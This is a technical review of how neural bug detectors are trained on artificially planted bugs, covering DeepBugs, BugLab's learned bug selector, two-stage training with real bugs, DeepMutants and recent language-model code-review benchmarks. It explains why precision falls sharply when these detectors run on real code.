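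The 68% precision also applies only to the highest-ranked warnings. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the three detectors produced 116,941 warnings, or about one for every 196 lines. Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 11,292, of which the 150 inspected warnings are little more than 1%. Precision is probably lower further down the list, where the detectors were less confident. The 116,941 warnings flag about 4% of the original expressions in the test files. If one expression in 1,000 were wrong and the detectors caught them all, only about 2% of the warnings would be correct. Pradel and Sen measured recall only on planted bugs, so the number of real bugs the detectors missed is unknown.

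### Labels from static analysers

The other automatic source of labels at the time was a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known bug patterns without running it. *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (2018) labels a C or C++ function "buggy" if the Clang analyser reports any problem in it, and "good" otherwise. In *Neural Bug Finding* (2019), Habib and Pradel studied what a network can learn from such labels. They ran Error Prone, Google's analyser for Java, on 112 open-source projects and trained a separate network for each of 20 common warnings. Each network read the first 50 tokens of a method and predicted whether Error Prone had flagged it.

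The results depended heavily on the mix of flagged and unflagged methods. The table gives the medians over all 20 warnings and the figures for EqualsHashCode, a warning about classes that define their own `equals` method but no matching `hashCode`. In the natural mix, Error Prone flags about one method in 1,100 with EqualsHashCode.

| Training set | Test set | EqualsHashCode: precision | EqualsHashCode: recall | Median precision | Median recall |
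|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half flagged | Half flagged | 98.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Half flagged | Natural mix | 8.2% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Half flagged, with similar unflagged methods | Natural mix | 8.8% | 85.3% | 0.6% | 80.9% |
| Natural mix | Natural mix | 39.7% | 5.9% | 70.6% | 31.3% |

Habib and Pradel examined the nearly perfect EqualsHashCode result and found that the network had learned to flag every method that begins `public boolean equals(Object`. It could hardly have learned the actual rule, because it saw one method at a time and `hashCode` is a different method. The shortcut worked on the balanced test set because few of the randomly chosen unflagged methods were `equals` methods, but it produced mostly false alarms on the natural mix. DeepBugs' accuracy figures also come from balanced test sets, so they are equally unsuitable as estimates of precision in use.

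Some shortcuts worked better. Error Prone warns about a method that overrides an inherited one without the annotation `@Override`. The network's input didn't include what a class inherits, but the network learned that methods named `toString` and `run` usually override something. With the natural mix in both sets, its precision was 80% and its recall 75%.

An analyser flags flaws in code that programmers really wrote, so the flaws appear in their natural surroundings and at their natural frequency, unlike those made by random swaps. But the warnings cover only patterns for which an expert has already written a checker, so training on them can't teach a network to find other kinds of bug. Habib and Pradel consider such a network unlikely to outperform the analyser. In an earlier study, they had found that leading analysers missed over 95% of nearly 600 real bugs.

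The network also inherits the analyser's false alarms. Habib and Pradel limited these by using an analyser tuned to keep them below 10%. *D2A* (2021) instead sorts an analyser's reports into likely true and likely false ones before using them as labels, but *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) still found many false positives in the resulting dataset.

Planting bugs requires only a rule for breaking code, which is often easier to write than a rule for recognising broken code. Pradel and Sen knew of no earlier name-based detector for wrong operators or wrong operands, so they had no tool of that kind to copy labels from. Planting also pairs every incorrect example with a correct version of the same code. The EqualsHashCode network treated the name `equals` as a sign of a bug, but a DeepBugs classifier can't do the same with `done`, because each call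 to `done` appears once with its arguments in the original order and once with them swapped.

A random rule can't teach a detector which mistakes programmers tend to make. *DeepMutants* (2021) argues that purely random generation fills a dataset with atypical bugs, and that a detector may then overfit to simple, unrealistic ones. The operator rule will also often pick an operator that programmers seldom use, so a classifier could score well on planted errors partly by flagging rare operators.

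### The variable-misuse task

Many later detectors train on a different naming error, in which a programmer uses the wrong one of several available variables. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) introduced this task, called variable misuse, in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, a few months before DeepBugs appeared. Instead of planting errors, they blanked out one use of a variable in existing C# code and trained a network to choose the original from all variables of a suitable type that the program could use at that point. With 3.8 alternatives on average, the network chose correctly 85.5% of the time in projects it had trained on and 78.2% in new ones. To find bugs, they looked for places where the network assigned high confidence to a different variable from the one in the code. A manual review of such places found three bugs in RavenDB, a database, and three in Roslyn,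 Microsoft's C# compiler.

A detector of this kind has to blank out every variable in turn. During training the rest of the program is assumed to be correct, but in use the bug is usually somewhere other than the blank, and it can mislead the network. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, measured a loss of about 4 to 15 percentage points in repair accuracy from such a bug, at the thresholds where the network still made many predictions. They turned variable misuse into a task with planted errors instead. Their rule replaces one variable in a Python function with another from the same function, and the network reads the whole result. This example derives from a real bug:

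```python
def validate_sources(sources):
    object_name = get_content(sources, 'obj')
    subject_name = get_content(sources, 'subj')
    result = Result()
    result.objects.append(object_name)
    result.subjects.append(object_name)
    return [result]
```

The last `object_name` should be `subject_name`. The programmer had copied the line above and forgotten to change the variable. The planting rule can create the same error from the correct function, and it labels both the position of the wrong variable and every position where the right one occurs. For each label, the network produces one probability distribution over the tokens. Half of the training examples are unchanged functions, for which the network learns to point to a special "no fault" token. *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) uses the same arrangement.

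On planted errors, the network of Vasic and colleagues located 71% of the bugs and both located and repaired 65.7%. They also collected 4,592 pairs of consecutive function versions that differed in a single variable, taken from the development histories of industrial projects. On the earlier versions, the network located only 21.9% of the presumed bugs and repaired 15.8%. It also raised a false alarm on about a third of the functions presumed correct. Code reviewers had explicitly marked only some of the changes as fixes for variable misuse, so some of the presumed bugs may not have been bugs, and the network would have been right not to flag them.

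## BugLab: a model that learns which bugs to plant

Pradel and Sen planted their naming errors at random, and so did Vasic and colleagues. Random errors are often easy to spot, and a detector that can already spot them learns little from more of them. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) therefore trained a second neural network, the selector, to choose the errors. For a given piece of code, the selector in their system, BugLab, picks one small change from a fixed list, and the detector has to find the change and undo it. The selector learns to pick changes that the detector gets wrong. Microsoft Research's *Finding and fixing bugs with deep learning* compares this to a game of hide and seek.

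### The list of rewrites

Allamanis and colleagues call each change a rewrite. Their Python implementation has four families of them.

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | A variable becomes another one that the code could use there | `len(name)` becomes `len(r)` |
| Argument swapping | Two arguments of a call trade places | `bar(b, c)` becomes `bar(c, b)` |
| Wrong operator | A comparison, arithmetic, Boolean or assignment operator changes, or a negation appears or disappears | `a > b` becomes `a <= b` |
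| Wrong literal | A whole number from −2 to 2 becomes another from that range, or `True` and `False` trade places | `return True` becomes `return False` |

These rules are stricter than those of DeepBugs. An operator can only be swapped for a compatible one, so "less than" can become "greater than" but not a plus sign. The list also includes an empty rewrite, which leaves the code unchanged. Each rewrite has an inverse, so the same list can be used to plant bugs and to repair them. Even a seven-line function in the paper allows 63 rewrites, and the functions in one of the test sets allow about 130 on average.

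To help the detector generalise, one variant of BugLab also rewrites the training code in ways that should not affect its behaviour. It renames variables, deletes comments, turns `a < b` into `b > a`, and swaps the two branches of an `if` statement while negating its condition. These changes are not labelled as bugs.

### The joint objective

Ideally, the detector would always train on the hardest rewrite of each function. To find that rewrite, one would have to run the detector on every candidate and repeat this as the detector improves, which is too expensive. The selector is a cheaper substitute that learns to predict which rewrites will be hard. In slightly simpler symbols, the objective that Allamanis and colleagues give for both networks is

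$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim C}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim S_\phi(s)}\big[\,L_\theta(\rho(s),\,\rho^{-1})\,\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the collection of training code, and s is a snippet from it, here a single function.
- ρ is a rewrite, meaning a rule together with the location where it applies, and ρ(s) is the function after the rewrite.
- ρ⁻¹ is the inverse rewrite at the same location, which is the repair that the detector should find.
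- S_φ is the selector, whose adjustable parameters are φ. It gives a probability to every rewrite that fits s.
- θ stands for the detector's parameters, and L_θ is the detector's loss, which is high when it gives the correct repair a low probability.
- The two 𝔼 signs stand for averages, the outer one over functions and the inner one over the selector's choices.

Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss and φ to raise it. Both networks have the same design. They take a function as input, in the form of a graph that links each token to its neighbours, to the grammar of the code and to other uses of the same variable. A graph neural network then computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with those of neighbouring nodes. From these vectors, the network calculates the probability of a location and the probability of a rewrite at that location, and multiplies the two. If the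 detector gives a probability of 0.6 to the right location and 0.5 to the right repair there, the correct answer has a probability of 0.30. The usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is then 1.20.

BugLab's objective resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in such a network can learn directly from the gradient of the other network's loss. BugLab's rewrites are discrete choices that gradients can't pass through, so Allamanis and colleagues train the two networks in alternation instead. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) later applied the same idea to mathematics, training a generator to make reasoning errors that deceive a process reward model.

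### One training round

Suppose the training code contains this function, which cuts long names to 22 characters and appends a random string:

```python
def make_id(name):
    r = get_rand_string(12)
    if len(name) > 22:
        name = name[:22]
    return name + "-" + r
```

The selector reads the function and gives each possible rewrite a probability. The training program uses these probabilities to draw five rewrites, applies each to a separate copy of the function, and adds the unchanged function as a sixth version. About 2% of the time, it picks at random without using the probabilities, so it occasionally tries rewrites that the selector has learned to rate as unlikely.

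The detector then trains on these versions. The right answer is a special location called NoBug for the unchanged function, and the changed location together with the original token for the others. After this update, the program measures the detector's loss on each version. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the round continues.

| Version | Correct answer | Detector's probability for it | Loss |
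|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | NoBug | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `return r + "-" + r` | The first `r` should be `name` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `if len(r) > 22` | `r` should be `name` | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `name = r[:22]` | `r` should be `name` | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| `if len(name) <= 22` | `<=` should be `>` | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| `if len(name) >= 22` | `>=` should be `>` | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The selector now trains to choose the version with the highest loss, here the last one. This update leaves out rewrites that weren't drawn, because the program has no loss for them. The unchanged version is also a candidate. If the detector kept reporting bugs in the original function, that version would have the highest loss, and the selector would learn to leave similar functions unchanged. The selector can therefore exploit false alarms as well as missed bugs.

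The two networks train in parallel. Each draws examples from its own pool, and an example leaves the pool after four uses. Other processes keep refilling the pools, using recent copies of both networks. The detector trains on 60 million examples in all, which takes about a week and a half on one GPU. Afterwards, the researchers discard the selector and keep the detector.

### Why a learned choice might beat a random one

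Allamanis and colleagues motivate the selector by noting that some bugs are harder to detect than others. In a function with two well-named variables, a detector may easily notice when one is used in place of the other. A wrong comparison operator in the same function can be much harder to identify, because "greater than" and "less than or equal" may both look natural. In `make_id`, the name `r` looks odd inside `len(r) > 22`, but to see that `<=` is wrong, a reader has to notice that cutting a short name to 22 characters does nothing.

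Random choice doesn't take into account what the detector has already learned. Nearly 60% of the bugs it plants are variable misuses, because functions contain so many variables. Once the detector gives the correct repair a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the detector learns almost nothing more from that example. A selector can instead choose rewrites that the detector still gets wrong. OpenAI's contractors later did this by hand when they replaced bugs that a critic caught too easily.

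### Results on planted and real bugs

Allamanis and colleagues compared the selector with two kinds of random planting to isolate its contribution. One detector trained on a fixed set of a million functions with random bugs. The other received fresh random bugs throughout training, as in BugLab, but from a selector that was equally likely to choose any rewrite.

One of the two datasets used to test the detectors, RandomBugs, has about 760,000 functions from 600 Python packages that the detectors had not trained on. Roughly nine in ten of these functions contain a randomly planted bug, and the rest are unchanged.

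PyPIBugs contains 2,374 real bugs. The researchers collected them by searching the histories of all accessible projects in the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, for changes that exactly matched one of BugLab's rewrites and were the only change to the code in their file. This gave about 9,000 candidates. One of the researchers read each change along with the developer's message and rejected those that didn't look like bug fixes, such as new version numbers or default settings. PyPIBugs is therefore unusually clean, but it contains only bugs that BugLab could in principle repair, so results on it don't measure what share of all real bugs the detector would find.

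The table gives the results for the graph network. The last column uses the repaired versions of the PyPIBugs functions, which are very likely correct.

| Training bugs | RandomBugs: fully correct answers | PyPIBugs: located | PyPIBugs: located and repaired | Repaired functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 62.4% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Random, always fresh | 69.4% | 27.0% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
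| Chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Chosen by the selector, with varied code | 70.3% | 33.5% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 30%, which roughly matches the rise from 20.0% to 26.4%. Only 3 of those 6.4 points, or about 70 more bugs out of 2,374, come from replacing random choice with the selector. Fresh bugs and varied code account for the rest. The selector's gain looks real, because it was similar, at 3.4 points, with another architecture, a transformer called GREAT. Varying the code slightly lowered GREAT's score.

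The last column is less favourable to the selector, because the detector trained on its bugs reported a bug in about two thirds of the repaired functions, compared with just over half for the detector trained on fresh random ones. Raising more alarms would by itself help a detector find more bugs. But when Allamanis and colleagues compared the detectors over all alarm thresholds, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.160 with the selector and 0.108 without it. The selector therefore helped, but a perfect detector would score 1, and both detectors were still poor at separating buggy functions from repaired ones.

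All the detectors did far worse on real bugs than on planted ones. The next table breaks this down by bug type for the best detector, which was trained on the selector's bugs and varied code.

| Type of bug | Planted bugs located | Real bugs located | Real bugs repaired, given the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 84.9% | 35.3% | 70.5% |
| Swapped arguments | 85.0% | 33.2% | 73.9% |
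| Wrong comparison operator | 83.9% | 33.7% | 66.1% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 71.8% | 27.6% | 96.9% |
| Other wrong binary operator | 83.0% | 27.2% | 54.3% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 96.1% | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Wrong literal | 71.7% | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The drop occurs for every bug type. It is largest for assignment operators, where a random rewrite often turns a plain `=` into a rare operator like `//=`, which is easy to flag. Repairing a bug is much easier than locating it, especially for Boolean operators, where the only alternative to `and` is `or`.

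The detector usually pointed to the wrong place when a bug was real, even if every function it saw contained a bug. When the researchers removed the NoBug option and gave it only buggy functions, it located 84.9% of the planted bugs and 37.6% of the real ones. The gap was almost the same as when the detector could answer NoBug, so hesitation to report bugs explains little of it. The real bugs in PyPIBugs had survived whatever checks developers ran before committing their code, and those checks probably removed many of the obvious ones.

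### Which bugs the selector learned to plant

To see whether the selector's bugs became harder, Allamanis and colleagues saved copies of it during training and had each copy plant 10,000 bugs. A finished detector from a separate run located and repaired 64.2% of the bugs from the copy saved after half a day and 60.5% of those from the copy saved after six and a half days. This drop is in the expected direction but small, and the mix of bug types changed more.

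| Type of bug | Random choice | Trained selector | Real bugs in PyPIBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 58.6% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Swapped arguments | 8.4% | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| Wrong literal | 11.6% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 8.2% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 2.2% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Other wrong binary operator | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

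The selector planted fewer variable misuses, as the researchers' contrast would suggest, but it didn't plant more wrong comparison operators. The increase was mostly in swapped arguments. Its mix is also slightly less realistic than the random one. To match the proportions in PyPIBugs, about 24% of the selector's bugs would have to change type, compared with about 19% of the random bugs. The advantage on real bugs therefore can't come from a better mix of types. It may come from harder examples within each type, as the researchers suspect. They conclude that BugLab's bugs are hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

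### Nineteen bugs in a thousand warnings

Allamanis and colleagues also ran their best detector on the 4,000 most downloaded packages in the Python Package Index and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 pointed to real bugs, which nobody had reported before. One was in a function that takes a room identifier and a title:

```python
def update(self, roomId, title, **request_params):
    check_type(roomId, basestring)
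    check_type(roomId, basestring)
```

The second check should be on `title`. The researchers reported 11 of the 19 bugs to the projects, which had accepted six of the fixes when the paper appeared. Three other bugs were already fixed or belonged to an abandoned project, and five were too minor to report. Most of the 19 were in tests, logging or error handling, where a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

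The paper reports a false positive rate of about 98%, meaning the share of the detector's warnings that were wrong, not the share of correct functions it flagged. Its precision, the measure used for other detectors, was 1.9%.

BugLab's detector, like Habib and Pradel's networks, scored much better on a balanced test. To compare it with CuBERT, another neural detector, the researchers mixed the 1,278 variable misuses in PyPIBugs with an equal number of presumably correct functions. BugLab's detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.84, so it flagged about 30% of the correct functions. If only one function in a hundred contained a variable misuse, its precision would be about 3%, or about 35 false alarms for every real bug it flagged.

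The three main results measure different things. About 81% of the answers on RandomBugs gave the right location, but those bugs came from the same rules as the training data. The detector found and repaired 26% of the bugs in PyPIBugs, which is a fairer measure of skill but doesn't measure how often it flags correct code. The scan comes closest to what a programmer would experience because it measures how many warnings on ordinary code are correct, and a detector can improve on the other two tests while remaining impractical.

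### When a rewrite is hard to detect because it is harmless

In the training round above, the rewrite with the highest loss was `if len(name) >= 22`, which isn't a bug. It differs from the original only for names of exactly 22 characters, and cutting those to 22 characters has no effect. The rewrite is an equivalent mutant, but BugLab labels it as an error and trains the selector to produce more like it.

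Random planting also produces harmless rewrites, but it doesn't favour them. Training a selector does, because nothing in the code shows the detector that a harmless rewrite is wrong. Once the detector learns to find a difficult real bug, its loss on that bug falls, and training no longer favours planting it as strongly. The loss on a harmless rewrite stays high for as long as the detector can't guess which version was the original. The selector's later bugs could therefore have been harder to find partly because more of them were harmless, which makes its progress harder to interpret.

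Allamanis and colleagues saw the consequences in the scan, where the detector often proposed changing `x.find(y) <= -1` to `x.find(y) == -1`. The two conditions are equivalent, because Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number. In other cases, the detector proposed replacing a variable with another that referred to the same object. Most of the false alarms concerned literals, many of which are settings such as the number of times a program retries a network request. Changing such a number usually reflects a different preference rather than a bug, and the researchers suspect that many of the selector's literal rewrites are of this kind. The problem doesn't show up in PyPIBugs, because the manual review removed most changes to settings.

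BugLab doesn't check for harmless rewrites, which leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Its rules exclude some implausible changes, but it doesn't run tests, and the researchers consider it practically impossible to collect representative runs of so many different programs. They recommend that future rewrite rules guarantee a change in behaviour. They also point to a reinforcement learning method by Dennis and colleagues that rewards a task generator according to the difference between two learners' scores. Applied to BugLab, this would reward a bug that one detector finds and another misses, but not a harmless rewrite that both get wrong.

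It is unclear how many of the false alarms come from mislabelled rewrites. In *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) suspect that mislabelled random mutants cause false alarms too. Their detector flagged 33% of presumably correct functions after training on mutants, and 19% after training only on real bug fixes. But the detector trained only on real fixes also found far fewer bugs, so it may have raised fewer false alarms just because it flagged less code overall.

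An independent test suggests that the selector made false alarms worse. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained one version of BugLab's graph network on random bugs and another on bugs from its selector, then tested both on real bugs among a much larger number of correct functions. For variable misuse, training on the selector's bugs raised the share of buggy functions that the detector flagged from 36% to 51%, but the share in which it also located the bug stayed at about 16%. The share of warnings that pointed to a real bug fell from 0.6% to 0.4%. For wrong binary operators, that share fell from 4.8% to 2.1%, again with almost no change in the number of bugs located. These figures depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which He and colleagues didn't tune.

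## Why detectors trained on synthetic bugs fail on real code, and a two-stage remedy

Detectors trained on planted bugs often score above 90% on test sets made the same way, but on real repositories fewer than one in ten of their warnings may be correct. BugLab's detector, for example, found 19 real bugs in 1,000 warnings. In a wider study of this drop that included BugLab's selector, He and colleagues attribute it to two differences between the training data and real code: real bugs are much rarer than planted ones and of a different kind.

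### What rarity does to precision

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct code. On a test set that is half buggy, its precision is 90%. Now suppose that only one site in 1,000 contains a bug, where a site is any place in the code that the detector checks. Among 100,000 sites there are 100 bugs, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 correct sites. Only 90 of its 10,080 warnings, or 0.9%, point to a real bug. In general,

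$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where r is the recall, f is the share of correct sites that the detector flags, and b is the share of sites that contain a bug.

Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 bugs would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%. A small balanced test set can't show whether a detector has reached that rate, because a detector that had reached it would probably raise no false alarms on a few hundred correct functions. He et al. cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, which would double the number of false alarms per bug in this example.

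### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the two causes, He and colleagues trained a variable-misuse detector on randomly planted bugs and ran it on three test sets. The detector was based on CuBERT, a network already trained on a large amount of Python code. It scored almost perfectly on 336 correct functions and 336 planted bugs. When they replaced the planted bugs with 336 real ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they kept the same real bugs but raised the number of correct functions to 61,539, precision dropped to 3%.

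The difference between synthetic and real bugs therefore mostly lowered recall, while the rarity of real bugs sharply lowered precision. Rarity alone would have made the detector impractical. The published precision and recall of a similar detector in the study imply that it flagged 119 of the 336 real bugs and about 3,350 correct functions. Even if it had found all 336 bugs with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been only 9%.

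### Planted bugs first, then real ones

He and colleagues address both causes by training in two stages. The first stage uses a large dataset with equal numbers of correct functions and copies with a randomly planted bug. The second uses a few hundred real bugs among a much larger number of correct functions. They train separate detectors for variable misuse, wrong binary operators and swapped arguments.

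| Bug type | Planted bugs, first stage | Real bugs, second stage | Correct functions, second stage | Correct functions per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 147,409 | 626 | 118,888 | 190 |
| Wrong binary operator | 150,825 | 872 | 73,015 | 84 |
| Swapped arguments | 157,530 | 469 | 82,442 | 176 |

As with PyPIBugs, the real bugs came from the histories of open-source Python projects, where a change matched the reverse of one of BugLab's rewrites. Other functions from the same repositories supplied the correct examples, and repositories without a matching change supplied the code for planting bugs. He and colleagues used half of the real data for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. They kept each repository in only one of these sets, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising a project it had seen before.

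Even this data contains too many bugs. It comes only from repositories with at least one known bug of the right type, so bugs occur at 10 to 24 times the estimated rate of one in 2,000, depending on the type.

The training loss also takes the imbalance into account. He and colleagues use focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the detector becomes more confident in the right answer:

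$$L = -(1-p)^2 \log p$$

Here p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so thousands of easy correct functions can't outweigh a few difficult bugs. The gain was small. With the ordinary loss, precision fell from 65% to 64% for variable misuse and from 52% to 49% for wrong operators. Giving the network a separate output for whether a function is buggy, instead of a "no bug" location, had a larger effect on variable misuse, raising precision from 49% to 65%.

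### What each stage contributes

The next table shows the results when He and colleagues left out a stage, merged the two, or used planted bugs in both. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on the real test set. A warning counts as correct if the function is buggy.

| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong binary operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% | 1.3% / 39.8% |
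| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Both sets merged into one stage | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% | 2.0% / 32.9% |
| Two stages, planted bugs in both | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% | 44.2% / 7.7% |
| Two stages, real bugs in the second | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% | 73.7% / 5.7% |

Without planted bugs, the detectors for variable misuse and swapped arguments labeled every function correct. With 626 bugs among nearly 119,000 correct functions, always answering "correct" is right more than 99% of the time, and there were too few bugs for the network to learn a better strategy. The planted bugs gave it enough examples to learn which features of the code matter. The variable-misuse detector began to report bugs only once the first stage was large enough. For wrong operators, real bugs alone were enough to train a working detector, but adding planted bugs raised its recall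 from 26% to 44%.

The fourth row shows the effect of making bugs rare, because its second stage has the realistic ratio but no real bugs. For variable misuse, the ratio alone raised precision from 3% to 36%, but recall fell sharply. Replacing the planted bugs in that stage with real ones improved both precision and recall. The benefit is less clear for swapped arguments. The detector found 14 bugs with 5 false alarms when the second stage used real bugs, compared with 19 bugs and 24 false alarms when both stages used planted bugs.

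Training order matters as well as the data. Merging the planted and real bugs into one training set wasted most of the real data, because the planted bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than a hundred to one.

The remedy misses more real bugs. The final variable-misuse detector found 46 of the 336 real bugs, whereas the one trained only on planted bugs found 119. Part of this drop comes from the choice of threshold. Measured over all thresholds, two-stage training did better than planted bugs alone, with three to four times the area under the precision-recall curve for variable misuse and wrong operators. The remedy also needs a capable network to start with. After the same two stages, a graph network first trained on bugs from BugLab's selector found only 2 of the 336 variable misuses.

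Richter and Wehrheim tried a similar recipe in the same year, with about 33,000 real bug fixes. Their network located and repaired 12.7% of the real bugs in PyPIBugs after training only on fixes, 25.1% after training only on mutants, and 39.0% after training on mutants and then fixes. When they instead repaired the buggy functions and planted random bugs in them for the second stage, the result was only 27.7%, so most of the gain came from the real bugs rather than the code around them. But they had repeated the buggy functions in the second stage until they were as frequent as the correct ones, and the final detector still flagged 29.5% of presumably correct functions.

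### Warnings on other repositories

He et al. then ran their detectors on repositories not used for training and inspected 100 randomly chosen warnings of each type. For wrong operators, they inspected another 100 after filtering out warnings about certain conventions.

| Detector | Bugs | Code quality problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong binary operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
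| Wrong binary operator, filtered | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

One of the variable misuses was in an image library's function for shifting a picture horizontally and vertically. The function compares each shift with a small threshold, but the last of its four comparisons uses the horizontal shift, `x_px`, instead of the vertical one, `y_px`. Half of the variable-misuse warnings pointed to real bugs, a much higher share than earlier detectors achieved.

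The wrong-operator detector mostly reported comparisons such as `x == None`, where Python convention prefers `x is None`. Developers often change the first form to the second, and the program that collected the real bugs had counted these changes as fixes. The 52% precision in the ablation table therefore partly measures how well the detector recognises a convention. For swapped arguments, 80% of the warnings were false alarms, mostly about project-specific functions the detector had never seen. The 74% precision on the test set was based on only 19 warnings.

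### DeepMutants: mutations that fit their context

When real bugs are scarce, researchers can also try to make the planted ones more realistic. In *DeepMutants*, published a year before their work on bug fixes, Richter and Wehrheim used a masked language model, a network that predicts a hidden token from the code around it. Their program hides a token, excludes the original from the model's predictions, and draws a replacement in proportion to the remaining probabilities. If the original token is `<` and the model gives `<` a probability of 0.80, `<=` 0.12, `!=` 0.05 and `>` 0.03, the program picks `<=` 60% of the time, `!=` 25% and `>` 15%, whereas a uniformly random rule would pick each equally often.

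The mutator and the detector train together. The mutator's first replacements are almost random, but later ones fit the code better, so the bugs become harder to find as the detector improves. Unlike BugLab's selector, which learns from the detector's mistakes, the mutator learns only to predict the original code. Neither system checks whether a replacement is harmless.

The table shows how often detectors with the same architecture located bugs in Java code. The planted test bugs came from random rules, and the real ones from a public collection of single-line bugs, with 118 variable misuses, 171 wrong operators and 839 calls to the wrong function.

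| Training bugs | Variable misuse: planted | Variable misuse: real | Wrong operator: planted | Wrong operator: real | Wrong function: planted | Wrong function: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.1% | 18.5% | 88.8% | 35.6% | 52.2% | 3.9% |
| From the language model | 48.5% | 32.5% | 87.0% | 43.3% | 53.8% | 8.7% |
| From the language model, then 2 million random | 85.1% | 24.5% | 91.7% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 9.6% |

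For variable misuse, training on the language model's bugs lowered the score on planted bugs by 37 points but raised the score on real bugs by 14. Anyone choosing a detector by its score on planted bugs would have picked one that located about 22 real bugs over one that located about 38. Further training on random bugs restored the score on planted bugs but lowered the score on real bugs by 8 points.

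The reversal is much weaker for wrong operators, where the drop on planted bugs was under two points and further training on random bugs improved both scores. For wrong functions, location accuracy did not drop. An older type of network trained on random bugs located 10.9% of the real wrong-function bugs, more than any detector in the table. A higher score on planted bugs can therefore accompany either better or worse results on real code.

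Detectors can score well on synthetic bugs partly because the test set contains the same giveaways as the training set. In a Java function discussed in *DeepMutants*, only one of the wrong variables has a suitable type, and a rule that picks at random would choose it less than 15% of the time. Any other wrong variable would produce code that doesn't compile. A detector can catch such bugs by noticing mismatched types, but developers rarely commit code that doesn't compile, so learning to spot these mismatches takes up training effort and is almost useless on real code.

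A smaller experiment in *DeepMutants* also found that a detector can do better on planted bugs but worse on real ones. A detector trained with DeepBugs' rule, which may replace an operator with any other, scored 89.0% on planted bugs of that type but 53.9% on real ones, where guessing gives about 50%. Training with a stricter rule that allows only compatible operators lowered the score on the rule's own bugs to 73.4% but raised the score on real bugs to 59.7%. In Richter and Wehrheim's later work, the second stage of training likewise improved the network's results on real bugs but reduced the share of mutants it located and repaired from 77.4% to 67.1%. They suggest that the network had forgotten patterns that help only with mutants.

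### Comparisons with language models

Recent comparisons often use language models that are prompted but not specially trained on planted bugs, so they test whether planted bugs are easier to find, but not whether training on them does harm. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to review code that describes hardware circuits. The real bugs were mistakes by other language models. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). They wrongly rejected 22% of the correct designs in one condition and 21% in the other, so replacing real bugs with planted ones made almost no difference to false alarms.

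False alarms matter less when a critic reviews freshly generated code, which is often wrong. One of the best reviewers in Mahmud's full benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed 3.5% of buggy designs and rejected 1.8% of correct ones. If one design in five were wrong, about 93% of its rejections would be justified, compared with 5% if one in 1,000 were wrong.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The best of its five models had an F1 of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones, and a program derived the labels for the real changes from the lines that changed, which may include refactoring. On another set of 50 real pull requests, with comments selected by people, the same model had an F1 of 0.364. Much of the gap may therefore come from the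 labels. The size of the changes probably contributes too, because *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that review agents catch fewer bugs in larger pull requests.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a language model both to plant bugs and to repair them, using tests to confirm that each planted bug broke the program. The model became better at repairing bugs made by language models but worse at repairing human ones, because tests can't establish whether a bug is realistic. A similar failure to transfer has occurred with training on errors planted in chains of reasoning.

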